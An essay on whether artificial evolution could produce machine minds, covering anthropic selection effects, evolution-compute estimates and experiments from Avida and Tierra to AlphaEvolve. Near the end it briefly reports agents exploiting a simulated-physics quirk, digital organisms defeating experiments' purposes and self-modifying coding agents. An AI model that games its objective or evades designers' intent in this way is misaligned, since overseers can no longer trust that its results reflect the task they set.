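The standard objection to SIA is the case of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. Before they run an experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. If the experiment favours the other theory by a million to one, the philosopher will still favour the one with more observers by a million to one. Brewer and colleagues regard this as a serious fault in SIA, while some philosophers accept the consequence.

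SIA leads to even stranger results if the universe might be infinite. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, anyone who gives a nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must, under SIA, become certain of it. A reader discussing their paper online replied that the problem comes from carelessly assigning probabilities to infinities. That may be true, but the problem is hard to avoid. In an infinite universe, both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence could produce infinitely many civilisations, so the factor of 10^1000 is meaningful only if we compare how common civilisations are in equal volumes of space. Followers of SIA then need a further rule for making such comparisons.

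SSA requires a reference class but doesn't specify which one to use. If the class in the coin toss contains only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, all of its members see the same thing whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the probability of heads stays at one half.

The choice of reference class matters much more for evolution. Suppose we widen the class to include clever animals such as crows, and that such animals are equally common under both hypotheses. Human-level beings would then make up a share of the class about 10^1000 times smaller under Hard Intelligence than under Non-hard Intelligence, so finding that we are human and not crows would favour Non-hard Intelligence about as strongly as SIA does. SSA treats our existence as neutral evidence only if the class excludes creatures that failed to reach our level. Under SIA the choice of class makes no difference,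 because counting more observers raises a hypothesis's probability by the same factor that our smaller share of them lowers it.

SSA also leads to the *Doomsday argument*, which many people find hard to believe. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If we are typical of all the people who will ever live, we should expect to be near the middle, with about another 100 billion to come. Sandberg calculates that a population of nine billion with lifespans of 100 years would add that many births in about 1,100 years. Under SIA, our existence is evidence for a longer future, because a longer future contains more people, and this exactly offsets the Doomsday argument's shift towards a shorter one. Sandberg reports no consensus on whether the Doomsday argument is wrong or, if it is, why.

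Brewer and colleagues propose a rule that avoids SIA's preference for large populations. They multiply the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance of picking that person at random from the reference class. In the coin toss, if each person in the first ten rooms has a tiny chance ε of being exactly you, the result is 10ε × 1/10 for heads and 10ε × 1/1,000 for tails, or odds of 100 to 1 for heads, as under SSA. They argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the main conclusions if the class is large enough for the question. They support this with intuitive arguments and leave a formal treatment for later.

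### Whether old evidence counts

Daniel Whitmire, whose argument Baak and Snoek use, thinks Carter made a more basic mistake. Carter claimed that we can learn nothing from life on Earth about how easily life begins, because its probability is 1 whether life begins easily or not. Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, replies that any known fact has a probability of 1 in this sense, so we should ask how probable it was beforehand. If a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed lands heads three times, that result had a probability of 1/8 if the coin is fair and 1 if it has two heads, so the chance that it is fair falls from 1/2 to 1/9. Philosophers call the difficulty of learning from facts we already know the *problem of old evidence*. Whitmire's argument is about life, but the same reasoning could apply to intelligence.

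Whitmire is right that already knowing a fact doesn't stop it from being evidence, but the coin example leaves out the selection effect, which his best example includes. Suppose a couple has an 85% chance of conceiving a child in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it, and that both cases are equally likely beforehand. Their child can infer with about 99% confidence that the parents used no contraception, even though the child would not exist if conception had failed. The inference is sound, but SSA supports it too. The world contains both kinds of couple, and if they are equally common, about 99% of the children conceived in a year come from couples who use no contraception. In the question about life, either all Earth-like planets produce life easily or none do, so there is no mixture of the two kinds of planet in which most observers would come from the kind that produces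 life easily.

In *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, Whitmire (2025) changes the example so that conception is either easy or hard for humans in general. This removes the mixture, but also the reason followers of SSA had for accepting the inference. The remaining argument is close to SIA's principle that our existence favours hypotheses on which we were more likely to exist. Whitmire doesn't rely on SIA and calls it controversial.

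The 2025 paper also corrects a mistake in the earlier one, which had treated an easy origin of life as almost certain from the start. Whitmire now starts by giving an easy and a hard origin equal probabilities. Like Carter, he assumes that unrelated processes seldom take similar lengths of time, so the average wait for life should be either much shorter or much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. As support, he notes that only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive isotopes have half-lives within a factor of ten of one year, the time Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Life is almost certain to begin on a given planet if the wait is much shorter, but the chance is below 1 in 10 if the wait is much longer. The existence of life on Earth therefore favours the shorter wait by more than 10 to 1, giving it a probability above 91%.

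This either-or choice would not work for intelligence, because our late arrival rules out a very short wait for it to evolve. Followers of Whitmire would then have to choose between a wait comparable to Earth's habitable lifetime and a much longer one. Their reasoning would favour the comparable wait, as SIA does.

The limit that Baak and Snoek base on Whitmire's argument has a further weakness. They reject theories that make even one civilisation in the observable universe very unlikely. But the observable universe is the region from which light has had time to reach us, so every observer is at the centre of their own observable universe, which contains at least their own civilisation. If the whole universe is vastly larger, this is true however rare civilisations are.

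Others who have studied the origin of life draw weaker conclusions from our existence. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, find that the appearance of life at least once on Earth only weakly limits how improbable its origin could be. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, accept the selection effect and point out that only a second, independent origin of life, on Earth or elsewhere in the galaxy, would be free of it.

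### The effect on the argument for machine minds

The evolutionary argument for AI needs the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. The self-indication assumption (SIA) supports this premise so strongly that most other evidence becomes irrelevant. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with a reference class of human-level beings, the support is mixed and perhaps moderate. Clever animals and the small number of hard steps that could fit into recent evolution count against some of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but our late arrival suggests it was not very easy either. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects do not defeat the argument under either assumption.

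There is no agreed way to choose between the rules, and SIA's enormous factors can't settle it, because they count as evidence only for someone who already accepts SIA. If we gave each rule a 50% chance of being right, the probability that intelligence evolves easily in the example with five obstacles would be about 78%, the average of nearly 100% under SIA and 56% under SSA. But a critic who finds SIA absurd would give it a much smaller chance, which would bring the result close to 56%.

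SIA favours worlds in which a planet like Earth has a reasonable chance of producing intelligence within several billion years, or perhaps worlds in which only one planet in many millions produces it. Re-running evolution on a computer might then need little or moderate luck, but even if we were fully confident in SIA, it could still take far more computation than anyone has.

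## How much searching evolution did, and what machines can skip

The computation needed to re-run evolution depends on where the re-run starts. Programmers can skip the origin of life. They can also skip evolving the molecules that supply cells with energy, because computers run on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom think evolving those molecules may have taken a large part of all the selection in Earth's history. A few lines of code can mix two candidate programs much as sex mixes two genomes. If the improbable steps toward intelligence were among those that programmers can skip or easily replace, intelligence could be absent from every other planet in the galaxy and still be easy for a computer search to find. Only improbable steps in the evolution of nervous systems, cognition or language would also be obstacles for machines.

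This division may be too simple. Eric Baum, whose 2004 book *What is Thought?* Shulman and Bostrom cite, argued that some developments relevant to AI came before nervous systems, because the way genomes are organised itself helps an evolutionary search. A small mutation can lengthen a leg while keeping its bones, muscles and blood vessels in proportion, whereas a random change to an ordinary computer program usually breaks it. If evolution needed billions of years to produce a code that tolerates random changes this well, programmers would have to invent an equivalent.

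### One lucky component

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), suggests how a single barrier in cognition could lie in our recent past. It divides human intelligence into an easy module, which selection can improve step by step, and a hard module, which selection cannot improve that way. In its account, our chimpanzee-like ancestors had only a rough substitute for the hard module that worked on a narrow range of problems. The hard module itself then appeared by luck, and ordinary selection quickly tuned the easy module to work with it. This fits the timing evidence, which allows for one extremely improbable step since the split from chimpanzees but probably not two.

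The post also conjectures that the hard module contains most of the design's complexity, and that the work of finding such a program grows exponentially with its length. But luck could not have supplied much complexity. Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. If each tried one random version of the module, and only the complete module was useful, they could expect to find one that needed 100 to 133 bits to be exactly right (2^133 is about 10^40). That is at most 67 letters of DNA. Under Hard Intelligence, in which one living planet in 10^1000 succeeds, luck adds only about 3,300 bits, or some 400 bytes, to a genome of 750 million bytes. The lucky component would therefore have to be tiny, and selection must have produced the rest in stages.

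A tiny component could still be decisive, and no computer could find the right 3,300 bits by random trial. The post concludes that people would have to copy the hard module from the brain. One reader objected that a problem can be impossibly hard at large sizes but manageable at the size that matters, and the post's author agreed that this was possible.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computation it would take to repeat evolution from the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. Testing the candidates is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation, and testing a brain probably means simulating it while it develops, learns and thinks. They therefore count neurons instead of animals. About 10^19 insects are alive today. Shulman and Bostrom assume that each has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, which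 is a deliberately generous figure and gives a total of 10^24. They multiply this by ten to cover all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with under 10^18 neurons between them.

The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the model includes. Computer scientists measure it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. FLOPS means operations per second. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life, so it needs a speed of

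10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOPS per neuron

A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, which gives the totals in the last column.

| Type of model | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
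| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range of speeds as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should apparently be 10^34, since 10^31 would require a model that uses only a thousandth of an operation per second for each neuron. The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10^31 FLOPS would take about 100 years, and reaching 10^34 would take about 120.

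Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, arrived at a total of about 10^41 FLOP. Her draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy tried to predict when people could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Evolution's computation was one of six biological yardsticks she used, and she gave it a weight of 10%. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list her inputs. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, about 10^21 of them were alive at any time, and the average one performed as much computation as a nematode worm, about 10^4 FLOPS:

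10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra estimates that animals together perform 10^25 FLOPS, the same total as Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons at one operation per second each. The match is partly a coincidence, because Cotra counts about a thirtieth as many neurons (at about 300 per nematode) but allows about 30 times as much computation for each.

The researcher Ege Erdil instead derived a ceiling from physics, as Ahuja and Schmidt describe. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, so the 4 × 10^24 joules that Earth absorbs from the Sun each year could power at most about 10^45 erasures at the temperature of Earth's surface. Erdil lowered this to 10^36 FLOP a year because one FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, living things use far more energy than the limit requires, and most sunlight never reaches an organism. Over a billion years,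 that makes 10^45 FLOP. The more detailed neuron models in the table exceed this ceiling, which is possible because simulating a process can take more computation than the process itself performs.

### The gap

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used to train an AI model was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Companies have probably trained larger models since, but they rarely disclose how much computation they used. Cotra's total for evolution is about 200 trillion times the Grok 4 estimate.

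Total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If training runs grew as quickly, they would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 28 years. Newly added capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate, training runs would take 36 years to reach 10^41 FLOP. But neither rate could last that long without enormous gains in energy efficiency. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, roughly what current AI chips achieve, 10^41 FLOP would need as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in 25,000 years.

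Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP between infancy and age 32, so training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation. A child can learn with so little partly because evolution has already built the brain it learns with. How much computation it takes to build a machine mind therefore depends on how much of evolution's work programmers have to repeat.

### Ways to search more cheaply

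Much of natural selection went into things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have been lethal many times before. Programmers can reward intelligence alone, make tests gradually harder, and change course when the search gets stuck. They can also retest a promising variant and keep it, whereas evolution often loses good variants by chance. In a large population, a mutation that increases an animal's number of offspring by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading, because its first few carriers may die young for unrelated reasons. It must therefore arise about 50 times, on average, before it catches on.

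Tests can also be much shorter than a life. Replacing 20 years of an ape's life with an hour of tests would reduce the computation needed about 175,000-fold. But an hour may be too short to show abilities that take years to appear, such as learning a trade. Cotra's estimates of the computation needed to train large neural networks depend heavily on how long each test must be. The median is about 10^31 FLOP if half a minute of activity is typically enough to score the model, and about 10^38 if it takes a year.

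Gradients may save even more. If a network has a billion weights, changing them one at a time to learn how each affects the score would take a billion trial runs. Gradient descent gets the same information with about as much computation as three runs. Evolution is less wasteful than one-at-a-time testing, since a population tries many mutations at once and sex combines the good ones, but mutations don't tend to go in a useful direction. However, gradients help only if small changes to the weights change the score smoothly.

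Programmers might also be able to ignore most of the animals. If each human brain performs 10^15 FLOPS, Cotra's central estimate, ten million people would perform about 2 × 10^36 FLOP in the 6 million years since our lineage split from the chimpanzees'. Even this overestimate of our ancestors' computation is 50,000 times smaller than Cotra's total. But to re-run only those 6 million years, programmers would have to start with a working ape's brain in software, which nobody has.

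These savings overlap, so we can't simply multiply them. Shulman and Bostrom write that, for all anyone knows, efficient search could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They doubt the savings would be enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which may need as many as 30.

### How much fits in a genome

Evolution searched among genomes, which hold far less information than the brains they produce. The human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a list of where 10^14 connections lead would fill about 460 trillion bytes, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes can therefore specify only general rules, such as which kinds of cell to make, where those cells should grow and how experience changes their connections.

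Selection also adds information to a genome slowly. If half of each generation survives to breed and offspring are copies of a single parent apart from mutations, selection can add at most about one bit per generation. At 25 years per generation, the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees would allow 240,000 bits, or 30,000 bytes. But our ancestors reproduced sexually, which raises the limit because offspring can combine useful mutations from both parents. In a simple model by the physicist David MacKay, the limit with sex is roughly the square root of the genome's size in bits. For a genome of six billion bits, that is about 77,000 bits per generation, which is too high for us to learn anything about human evolution from it.

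The small size of the genome suggests that the design of a brain that can learn to be intelligent is fairly short. Cotra estimated how much computation training might take if researchers had to find only as many numbers as the genome has bytes. Her median was about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, some 30 million times less than her total for evolution. But a short design can still be hard to find, like the code to a safe. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a program that builds a whole brain from so few numbers, and noted that gradient-based training might not work on such a program.

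### Bodies and surroundings

The neuron counts leave out animals' bodies and the world they lived in. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that this makes Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP too low, possibly by many orders of magnitude. The size of the error depends on how detailed the simulated world must be. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would add about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and hardware for simulating the atmosphere about 4 × 10^29, both negligible beside Cotra's total. However, these figures are for one shared world. A commenter on Sempere's post considers giving every worm its own graphics card, which would bring the total to about 10^48 FLOP. Simulating every atom could take 10^60 or more.

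Shulman and Bostrom think a close copy of nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial world could reward abstract reasoning and leave out conditions that favour fast instincts or sharp eyesight. They also consider giving the simulated brains robot bodies in the real world, which would remove the need to simulate physics. But the robots would have to operate in real time, so important evolutionary developments might take millions of years.

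### If one Earth was not enough

All of these totals assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough. If only one in a million planets with nervous systems produces human-level intelligence, programmers should expect to need about a million runs, which would raise Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^47. Erdil raised this problem in an online discussion, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, and pointed out that observation selection effects make it very hard to put an upper limit on the number of planets needed. In Hard Intelligence the factor is 10^1000, which no improvement in efficiency could offset.

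The AI researcher John Schulman replied that many short runs are much less useful than one long run. Carter's model shows why. In the earlier example, with four hard steps that each take 52 billion years on average, only about one planet in 240,000 completes all four during its 5.2 billion habitable years. But a simulated planet never becomes uninhabitable, so a single run would complete the four steps in 208 billion years on average, only 40 times one planet's habitable period. Erdil then estimated that with ten hard steps, even if just one planet in 10^20 succeeds, the run would need to be only about 100 times as long as that period.

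This saving disappears if there is only one hard step, because running one planet a million times as long then gives no better odds than running a million planets. The evidence from Earth does not rule out a single hard step in cognition. If the only hard steps came before nervous systems, programmers can skip them, and the total does not need to be multiplied to account for them.

One participant in the discussion rejected the whole approach, arguing that a theory that AI needs as much computation as evolution used fails to explain the success of today's neural networks. Erdil answered that the amount evolution used is an upper bound on what AI might need, not a central estimate. A reply in *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines* adds that for decades the human brain was the only intelligent system available for comparison, but researchers can now measure directly how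 AI systems' skills improve with more resources.

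## What artificial evolution has produced

Researchers have run variation and selection on computers since the 1950s, and none of these runs has produced anything like general intelligence. The experiments are still informative because, as with laboratory bacteria and yeast, researchers can repeat a run, change one condition and count the failures. The experiments differ mainly in how much the programmer decides in advance.

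### Rewards along the way

In Avida, short computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used it to study how evolution can produce an ability that needs many parts working together. They started each population with 3,600 copies of a program they had written by hand. Fifteen of its 50 instructions made it copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Random errors replaced, inserted or deleted an instruction about once in every four or five copies. Each new program overwrote a neighbour or its own parent, so a lineage could spread only by copying itself faster than the others.

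The researchers gave a program extra processing time if it performed any of nine logical operations on numbers it had read, and they roughly doubled the reward with each increase in difficulty. The easiest operations made a program run twice as fast. The hardest, EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and marks where they match, made it run 32 times as fast. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

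EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The researchers then ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. It evolved in none of them, although they produced about 75% more variants. At 95% confidence, a population's chance of evolving EQU without the smaller rewards is therefore below about 7%.

Luck alone was not enough to produce a program that performs EQU. Sixteen particular changes to the ancestor would have produced one. With 26 possible instructions in each place, the chance of getting all 16 right at random is about 1 in 4 × 10^22, and the 50 populations together tried only about a billion variants. Many other programs also perform EQU, but evidently too few for a blind search to find one.

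In the successful populations, the programs that gave rise to EQU could already perform four to eight of the simpler operations. In the population the researchers studied most closely, EQU depended on 35 instructions, 22 of which were also needed for simpler operations. The final mutation changed a single instruction. The mutation just before it had disabled one of the simpler operations and cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet when the researchers reversed it, EQU stopped working. The last step was small but depended on the particular mutations that came before it, as with citrate use in bacteria.

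Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that complex traits can evolve, but it does less to support the evolutionary argument for AI, because people chose the nine operations and set the rewards. Nobody did this for our ancestors, and the breeding experiments with flies and guppies suggest that small steps towards intelligence often reduce the number of offspring. A programmer who rewarded only human-level intelligence would probably fail, just as EQU failed to evolve in the 50 populations where it was the only operation rewarded.

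However, the programmer would not need to know the exact route. The researchers also tried 36 environments in which one or two of the simpler operations earned no reward. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, and at least once in every environment. A search can apparently succeed if there are enough useful steps in roughly the right direction. These steps were easy to list for EQU because all nine operations belong to the same small branch of logic, but nobody has a similar list for general intelligence.

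### Worlds without a goal

The biologist Thomas Ray thought that selection by a researcher's criteria could never be as creative as natural selection. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a world that rewards no tasks. Ray wrote one self-copying program of 80 instructions and put it in a memory with room for 60,000. Its descendants soon filled the memory. From then on, the system made room for new programs by deleting others, starting with old ones and those that made many errors.

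Parasites appeared within a few million instructions of running time. A change to a single bit could make a program miscalculate its own length and produce offspring of only 45 instructions, which lacked the code for copying. These offspring reproduced by running a neighbour's copying code. Programs that resisted the parasites then evolved, followed by parasites that overcame the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" evolved later. They took control of a parasite's processor and made it copy them instead. After the hyper-parasites had driven the parasites extinct, some programs evolved that could reproduce only next to similar programs. Then 27-instruction cheats evolved that exploited this cooperation.

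Ray had planned none of this, and concluded that it is "rather easy to create life". But he had supplied the ancestor and designed its language to tolerate mutation better than ordinary machine code does. The language had only 32 instructions, and a program found the code it needed by matching a short pattern rather than by using an exact address. If Baum is right about genomes, Ray's design provided some of what biological evolution had to produce first.

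In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without an ancestor program. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In their main language, only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, the computer joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and then separated the halves. It did not score the strings, and it never added or removed any. Within 16,000 rounds, self-copying programs had taken over in about 40% of 1,000 runs.

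The researchers recognised a takeover by compressing the whole collection, since many copies of one string compress far better than random bytes. They tested whether the first replicators had been present by chance at the start. If so, takeovers should have come quickly, but only 3 of 1,000 runs had one within 128 rounds. When the researchers added one hand-written replicator at the start, 22% of runs had a takeover in that time. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because the programs rewrote themselves and each other.

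Two years later, some of the same researchers challenged this conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that could identify a single replicator, so they no longer had to wait for one to take over. They compared the interacting programs with a process that just generated random strings and tested each one.

| How the strings arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
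|---|---|
| Programs interacting in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful number counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction was only about six times as efficient as pure chance, and random strings with more instructions in them were 11 to 53 times as efficient as interaction. The comparison slightly favors the random strings, because people chose their better mixture of bytes. When the researchers changed only one byte in 50 at a time, about as many as interaction changes, and made all bytes equally likely, the search needed 200 million tests. Interaction therefore helps a search that has no information about which bytes matter, but very simple information about them helps more. Once replicators existed, they needed interaction to spread.

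Replicators can arise by chance here because they can be very short. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had also found self-copying programs by random search, in the language Lisp. In one language that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes. No replicators appeared in it, even after they modified the language so that 25 bytes were enough. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random 25-byte string would have about a 1 in 10^60 chance of working.

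The origin of replication in software can therefore be almost certain or practically impossible, depending on the programming language. A programmer's choice of language can thus greatly affect an apparently unguided search. This has little direct bearing on machine minds, because programmers who want to evolve intelligence can start with programs that already reproduce.

### Why the novelty runs out

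Researchers call a system *open-ended* if it can keep producing new kinds of organism, as life on Earth has for billions of years. Most artificial worlds are not open-ended. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* describes the usual pattern as an initial burst of adaptation, after which the population settles on a design that no small change improves.

Tierra sometimes escaped from such a state, but without much progress. In Ray's long runs, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within another one or two million executed instructions. But longer programs are not necessarily more complex. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured complexity in a run that favoured neither large nor small programs, and found that the programs grew longer without becoming more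 complex.

One likely reason is that these worlds contain little to adapt to. Tierra offers only processing time and memory, so once a program copies itself efficiently, it can improve mainly by exploiting other programs. Such conflicts preserve variety. In a test without mutation, Ray started with programs of 20 sizes, and after 30 million instructions only eight sizes remained. When he added a parasite, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite's. But parasites and hosts in Tierra compete only over copying, which requires no understanding of a wider world. *Creativity in Evolution* criticises the designers of such systems for thinking almost entirely about how individuals reproduce and hardly at all about how to build an environment.

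Copying errors also limit how long a program can become. If each instruction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, an 80-instruction program copies itself perfectly 92% of the time, but a 1,000-instruction program only 37% of the time. Two of Ray's communities died out soon after programs of 700 to 1,400 instructions came to dominate them. Ray suspected that mutations had "melted" their genomes, because he had not lowered the mutation rate as the programs grew.

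Researchers have not fully agreed on what counts as open-ended, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025). The paper describes the idea as the continuing production of new, adaptive structures with no built-in limit on diversity or complexity. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions require researchers to decide in advance what to count, although an open-ended system may produce things nobody thought of counting. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer, who must keep finding the system's products new and also be able to learn from them. Television static would not qualify because, although it is always new, an observer can't use past static to predict what comes next.

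Researchers often measure open-endedness by tracking how long genes or other components persist. Each component scores one point for every time step it has existed, and a population's total is the sum for the components still present. If the total keeps rising, evolution may be accumulating useful components. But some components persist by luck, so researchers also run a *shadow* population, in which births and deaths happen at the same moments but to randomly chosen components. Subtracting the shadow's scores leaves the part due to selection. A system passes this stricter test only if the adjusted total keeps growing and components with significant adjusted scores keep appearing.

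de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied both tests to a world of simulated creatures that eat each other and inherit traits such as speed and lifespan. The unadjusted total kept rising in 8 of 20 runs, but no run passed the stricter test. They judged the curves by eye, and say that the result might differ if they counted species and not genes. According to de Pinho and Sinapayen, the fossil record passes tests of this kind, two early artificial worlds failed, and only a few programs, such as one called Geb, have shown signs of open-endedness.

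But meeting this standard may not mean much. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models that met an earlier version of it, and found them so unimpressive that he concluded the standard must be missing something. Bacteria have evolved for billions of years without developing intelligence, which suggests that even a system everyone agreed was open-ended might never produce it.

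### Opponents and changing tasks

A population that stops improving because its environment offers no new challenges might keep improving if the environment changed along with it. Competition is one way to arrange this. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps, rewarding them only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to climb over the barricades with ramps, and the hiders learned to put the ramps out of reach beforehand. The seekers then discovered that a quirk of the simulated physics let them ride across the room on top of a box. Nobody had planned this, but the agents could discover only so much in a game with so few objects.

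*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) lists POET, also from 2019, among several methods for generating new environments. POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses while randomly changing the courses and keeping those that are neither too easy nor too hard. It also moves walkers between courses, since a way of moving learned on one may be an intermediate step toward solving another. POET finds some of these steps automatically, whereas people had to choose them in Avida, but all of its courses test the same skill.

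DeepMind's XLand (2021) generated a very large number of tasks, such as finding an object or keeping it away from an opponent, by varying both the simulated world and the game. It trained agents on those that suited their current ability. The agents made some progress on many games they had not seen in training. An agent trained in a later version of XLand in 2023 could work out unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts. This ability is more general than anything in Tierra or Avida, but it extends only to simulated rooms whose objects and rules people designed.

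These experiments support the idea that a varied environment leads to more varied abilities. They are weaker evidence about natural selection, because people defined success in all three experiments, and in hide-and-seek and XLand, gradient descent changed the agents' neural networks in a calculated direction.

### When a language model proposes the changes

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly used large neural networks to guide artificial evolution. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) introduced ASAL, which uses a network trained on images and text to evaluate videos of simulations. ASAL can search for a simulation that matches a description, one that keeps producing new patterns, or a diverse collection of simulations. It found previously unseen forms in two well-known artificial worlds, Lenia and Boids. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using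 Vision-Language Models* (2025) added a second network that generates new targets during the search. In both methods, the measure of what is interesting comes from a network trained on human pictures and words.

*TerraLingua* instead fills the world itself with agents run by language models, which are networks trained on text. As in Tierra, nobody gives the agents a goal, but these agents can use language from the start.

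AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are computer programs. A language model creates new candidates by rewriting some of the better programs, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), people have used AlphaEvolve to improve data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design, and to find new mathematical constructions. An open-source system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

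People still guide these searches closely. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a user supplies instructions for the task, a first program and an evaluator that scores the results. Choosing these well can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

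The variants are not blind either. Suppose a program needs one particular line of ten characters, with 100 possible characters in each place. Random typing would need about 10^20 attempts, while a language model that gave each correct character a 50% chance would need about 1,000. The model can do this because it has learned from an enormous amount of code that people wrote, including code for similar problems, whereas mutations in Avida and in animals are not guided by such knowledge.

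The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same method to programs that write programs. Its name refers to a theoretical machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks some of them as parents and has each modify its own code. Because it keeps many different lines going, an agent that is mediocre now may still have successful descendants. People fixed the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents cannot change them.

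Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

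Such systems may become very capable, but they can't show that blind variation finds intelligence, because the language model already has much of the relevant ability before the search begins. They do support Moravec's view that a search guided by knowledge can be far faster than natural selection.

### What the missing minds tell us

Artificial evolution often surprises the people who run it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose digital organisms defeated the purpose of an experiment, exposed unknown bugs or evolved behaviour strikingly like that of living things. Ray's ancestor program in Tierra, for example, measured its own length by finding a marker at each end. In one run, programs evolved that had lost the end marker and instead measured the distance from the start to a marker in the middle, then doubled it.

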